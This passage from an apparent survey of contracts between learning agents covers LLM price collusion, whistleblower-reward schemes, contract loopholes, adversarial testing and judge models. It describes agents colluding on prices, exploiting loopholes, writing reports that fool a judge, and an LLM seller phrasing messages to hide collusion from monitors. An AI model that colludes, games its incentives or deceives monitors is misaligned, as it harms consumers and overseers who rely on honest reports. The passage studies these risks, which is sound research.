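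A regulator also needs to know what keeps prices high. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compare how its rival behaves in the two markets. They trained one version of a small language model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that undercut it. Each version could earn nearly full cartel profits when it played a copy of itself, so a regulator could not tell the two pairs apart from prices and profits alone. The first version did not react to price cuts, so a competitor that undercut it would profit. The second matched price cuts, which made a large enough cut unprofitable, but only four of its nine training runs produced a model that both matched cuts and kept prices high.

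*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests rewarding agents that report collusion, but does not test the idea. If the reward is too large, agents could profit by colluding and taking turns reporting each other. Suppose two colluders gain 2 each, and when one reports the other, the reporter gets a reward of 3 and its partner pays a fine of 5. Together they still gain 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. In this example, the reward would have to be less than 1 to make the scheme unprofitable.

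### Better measures and adversarial tests

Loopholes require different remedies because the problem is what the contract rewards. Adding conditions closes gaps but makes good contracts harder for learners to find. A better measure can help without making the search harder. In the river example, the group could pay the cleaner 0.01 per step for every piece of waste below 100, instead of paying for each piece removed. The cleaner would then earn 0.9 with 10 pieces left and 0.1 with 90 left, and would lose money by tipping waste in. Learners would still have only one number to find. But the cleaner's pay would depend partly on how much waste others produce, and the cleaner could push waste into a part of the river that the system does not measure.

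A designer can also look for loopholes before a contract becomes binding by training an adversary in simulation. The adversary is rewarded for earning as much as possible under the contract while doing as little as possible to serve the contract's purpose. This reward can depend on information that the real contract cannot use. For example, an adversary rewarded for high pay and poor apple growth might learn to keep the river at 90 pieces of waste and still collect its full fee. The designer would then change the terms and train a new adversary.

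A contract may have loopholes even if an adversary finds none. Tran and Yu's language models rarely tried starting a price war, so they never learned to use one to deter an undercutting rival, although it would have paid off. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned the strategy, but in three of four runs they used it mostly in situations like those where it had been forced. An adversary could likewise miss a loophole that requires an unusual series of actions, because it would rarely try that series.

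Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recommend searching their enforcement rules for loopholes, but nobody appears to have used a trained adversary to test a contract between learning agents before the contract took effect.

### Short terms and renegotiation

A short contract limits the damage from a loophole that nobody found in time. If the group loses 1 unit per month to a loophole, it can lose 6 units under a six-month contract but only 1 under a one-month contract.

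But a short contract also gives weaker protection to an agent that invests. Suppose a cleaner can buy equipment for 6 that is useful only on this river and costs nothing to run. The equipment saves the group 2 per month for six months. If the contract pays the cleaner 1.5 per month for the whole period, the cleaner and the group each gain 3. With monthly contracts, the group can cut the pay to 0.1 after the first month, once the cleaner has bought the equipment. The cleaner would accept because 0.1 is better than nothing, but it would lose 4 overall. If it expects this, it will not buy the equipment.

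The parties could instead sign a long contract and allow changes that both accept. An agent that profits from a loophole would then demand payment for closing it, so agents would have reason to look for loopholes. Agents may also fail to renegotiate. In the fishing game, the LLM agents usually didn't renegotiate inefficient contracts.

Weaker commitment can also be an advantage, because it would undo threats like the outsider's against Row.

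No experiment appears to have compared contract lengths to see how learners trade off loopholes against investment.

### A judge who interprets purpose

A judge could decide after the fact whether an agent has served the contract's purpose, and so deal with loopholes that nobody foresaw. For example, the judge could refuse to pay for waste that the cleaner itself had tipped into the river. But agents could then profit by misleading the judge.

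In the earlier case, the cleaner earns 1 per unit, honest cleaning costs it 0.5 and the trick costs it 0.1. Suppose the judge refuses payment for 60% of tricks and, by mistake, for 10% of honest work. Honest cleaning then nets 0.4 on average and the trick nets 0.3. If the cleaner learns to write reports that lower the judge's refusal rate for tricks to 40%, the trick nets 0.5 and becomes the better choice.

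LLM agents already adjust their words when they know someone is monitoring them. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, one seller planned a message to find out what the others thought "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

A judge model interpreted the agreements in ordinary language in the coloured-tile game, but Wyse and colleagues did not train agents to influence it. No experiment appears to show how long a judge would remain reliable against agents that learn from its rulings.
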